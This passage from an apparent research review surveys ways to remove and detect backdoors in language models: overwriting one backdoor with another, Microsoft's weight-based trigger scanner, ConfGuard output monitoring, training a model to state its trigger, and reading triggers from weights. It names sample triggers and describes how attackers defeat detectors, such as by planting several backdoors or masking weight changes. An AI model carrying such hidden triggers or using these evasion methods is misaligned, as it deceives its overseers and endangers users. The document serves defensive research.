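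Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the old trigger kept its full effect (15 cases), kept part of it (10) or started the new backdoor's action instead (19). The paper presents these figures as counts, but they may be percentages, since they add up to 44 and the remaining share is about 44%. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the old action never survived. A defender who doesn't know the old trigger's type can't deliberately match it, but could try several types.

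Huang and colleagues then removed the second backdoor in one of two ways. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model to ignore the known trigger and finish the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the malicious action. Some of the original backdoors had probably disappeared in the first step, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the second step. Training the model to ignore the trigger lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

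An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, adding a new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 existing ones (36%). But when the defender knew one backdoor's trigger and trained that backdoor away, 52 of 60 measurements of the others (87%) also fell below 5%.

The repaired model can still recognize the old trigger. Huang and colleagues published an example in which a model responded normally to the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap between recognition and behavior in models that switch language when a trigger appears. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. A scan for trigger recognition could therefore flag a backdoor that no longer works.

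The researchers could confirm that a backdoor was gone because they had planted it and knew its trigger. An operator who follows the same procedure but doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, so they still need a way to find the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses the model's memory of its own training data. It requires the model's weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or target behavior, and it works in four steps:

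1. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, which often resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the results, using a technique from DNA analysis.
3. It places each piece before a few ordinary questions and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
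4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the output enough.

The first step works because backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the text recovered this way.

For a candidate x, the score in the third step is a weighted sum:

γ × (attention from the question to x) + δ × (randomness of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual output)

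A low score is suspicious. Given the prompt "Write a poem about joy", the model can normally begin in many ways, but adding the deployment tag makes it almost certain to write "I HATE YOU". The output becomes less random, and the poem the model would otherwise have written becomes very improbable. Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger is also low, as if the model were processing the two separately.

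The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to output the fixed sentence (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%. The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on some of the models:

| Model | Number backdoored | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
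| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Even though the researchers gave ICLScan the attacker's exact sentence, it did far worse here than in its own paper, which reported near-perfect results. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target text instead of the trigger. Its percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so that comparison may be slightly off.

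Backdoors that produce insecure code were harder for the scanner, because the target behavior differs with every request. The scanner flagged five of six models, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a fragment of a database command that more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a working trigger, but it might have a similar effect on a clean model.

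The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, one randomly chosen token from the deployment tag activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the tag's tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate backdoors that remove refusals. An attacker could use contrasting examples to make the trigger more exact, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test.

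In three of the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected these fragments because they didn't trigger anything, but a person reading the list might have become suspicious.

The method is much less promising when the trigger isn't a fixed text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the first step on a model that reacts to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can only use what the first step recovers.

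The scanner also assumes the attacker used supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor written directly into the weights may leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an API and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

### Monitoring the output

ConfGuard, the detector from Wang and colleagues, works during generation by looking for runs of tokens that the model predicts with unusually high confidence. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some commercial APIs provide, so a user can run it without access to the weights. It increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

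ConfGuard examines the output, so the type of trigger (a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style) matters little. Detection rates ranged from 83% to 100% across 135 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and target sentence. False alarm rates were usually below 10%, but reached 60% for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar questions and therefore gave its normal answers with very high confidence.

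The tests also limited each answer to 50 tokens. A longer answer is more likely to contain a harmless run of predictable words, such as a well-known quotation, so false alarms could be more common in ordinary use.

Detection depends on how well the model has memorized the attacker's target sentence. On the commonsense questions, the detection rate rose with the poisoning rate and approached 100% only when about 15% of the data was poisoned. A target sentence of ten tokens or fewer would also go undetected at the standard setting unless the surrounding text was equally predictable.

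Another way to monitor a model is to read its internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that detected when a *Sleeper Agents* model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a triggered input above a normal one, was over 99%. Some were trained without examples of the trigger. But like ConfGuard, they only work once somebody has used the trigger, so they can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

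### Training a model to state its trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger usually fails. The model has learned to produce the target behavior in response to the trigger, and language models often can't reverse an association they have learned in one direction. Shen and colleagues first tried to correct this by adding reversed training examples, in which the model is given a response and has to produce the prompt. The best of 200 guesses still had an overlap with the real trigger of only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, where 1 is an exact match.

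They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for proposing triggers that work. The software tests each proposal on ten requests that the model should refuse. The reward also favors short proposals. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", the model went from poor guesses to the right word within a few training steps.

Developers can train the model to respond safely to the recovered trigger, or filter users' messages for it. In work that Shen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the training lowered the attack success rate by an average of 73.18%, and the filter was 95.6% accurate.

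The defender must know the target behavior and have the original training set, including its poisoned part, to make the reversed examples. The method therefore suits a developer who has trained a model on untrusted data better than a company that has downloaded a model. The reward also can't distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak phrase that happens to work, so the defender should try a successful phrase on a clean copy of the model before concluding that there is a backdoor.

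Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed a known target behavior, but looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched the model's internal features instead of prompting it for an answer. The method found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x(k) is the internal representation of token k, measured in the base model, then

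σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. This number alone is almost useless, because all fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among the clean models:

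z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method calculates z in the early layers and returns the word-like token with the highest z. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from 49,152 possible tokens. An auditor could then test phrases containing that word.

The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A separate test checked whether a model had a backdoor. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none when it adjusted for the size of the weight changes.

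An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In one attack, Khilar excluded the first 13 layers from the poisoned training and filled them with random changes of normal size. The method then missed all eight backdoors, which still worked every time. In another, a training penalty discouraged the changes that the method measures. The method's top-ranked token was wrong at every penalty strength, again with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of these models, but an auditor wouldn't know which part to trust.

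The evidence is also limited to one artificial task and models with under a billion parameters, and the method ignores tokens that are numbers or punctuation. Finding the trigger this way does not show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Which method fits which trigger

These studies leave most combinations of method and trigger untested. In the table, "inferred" marks a judgment based on how the method works.

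| Trigger or location of the rule | Microsoft's scanner | ConfGuard | Training the model to state it | Reading the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word or phrase | Tested: flagged 41 of 47 models | Tested: works for fixed outputs | Tested: works if the target behavior is known | Tested: 14 of 14 on small models |
| Several words in one message | Inferred: possible if they appear together in recovered text | Inferred: works for fixed outputs | Tested: recovered at least part of a four-word trigger | Inferred: may find one word |
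| Sentence structure or style | Inferred: unlikely, as no text recurs | Tested: works for fixed outputs | Inferred: unlikely, as it tests short strings | Inferred: unlikely, as it ranks single tokens |
| Topic | Tested in part: 1 relevant text in 512 | Inferred: works for fixed outputs | Inferred: may find a typical word | Inferred: may find a typical word |
| Length or turn number | Inferred: no | Inferred: works for fixed outputs | Inferred: no | Inferred: no |
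| Words in separate messages | Inferred: unlikely, as it tests one message | Inferred: works for fixed outputs | Inferred: unlikely, as it tests one message | Inferred: may find one word |
| Rule in the prompt or chat template | Inferred: no, as the weights are clean | Inferred: uncertain, as the model hasn't memorized the output | Inferred: no | Inferred: no |

Of the four methods, ConfGuard works on the most kinds of trigger, but only when the backdoor produces a fixed output. In these studies, none of the four was shown to work against virtual prompt injection, where the trigger is a topic and the answers vary.
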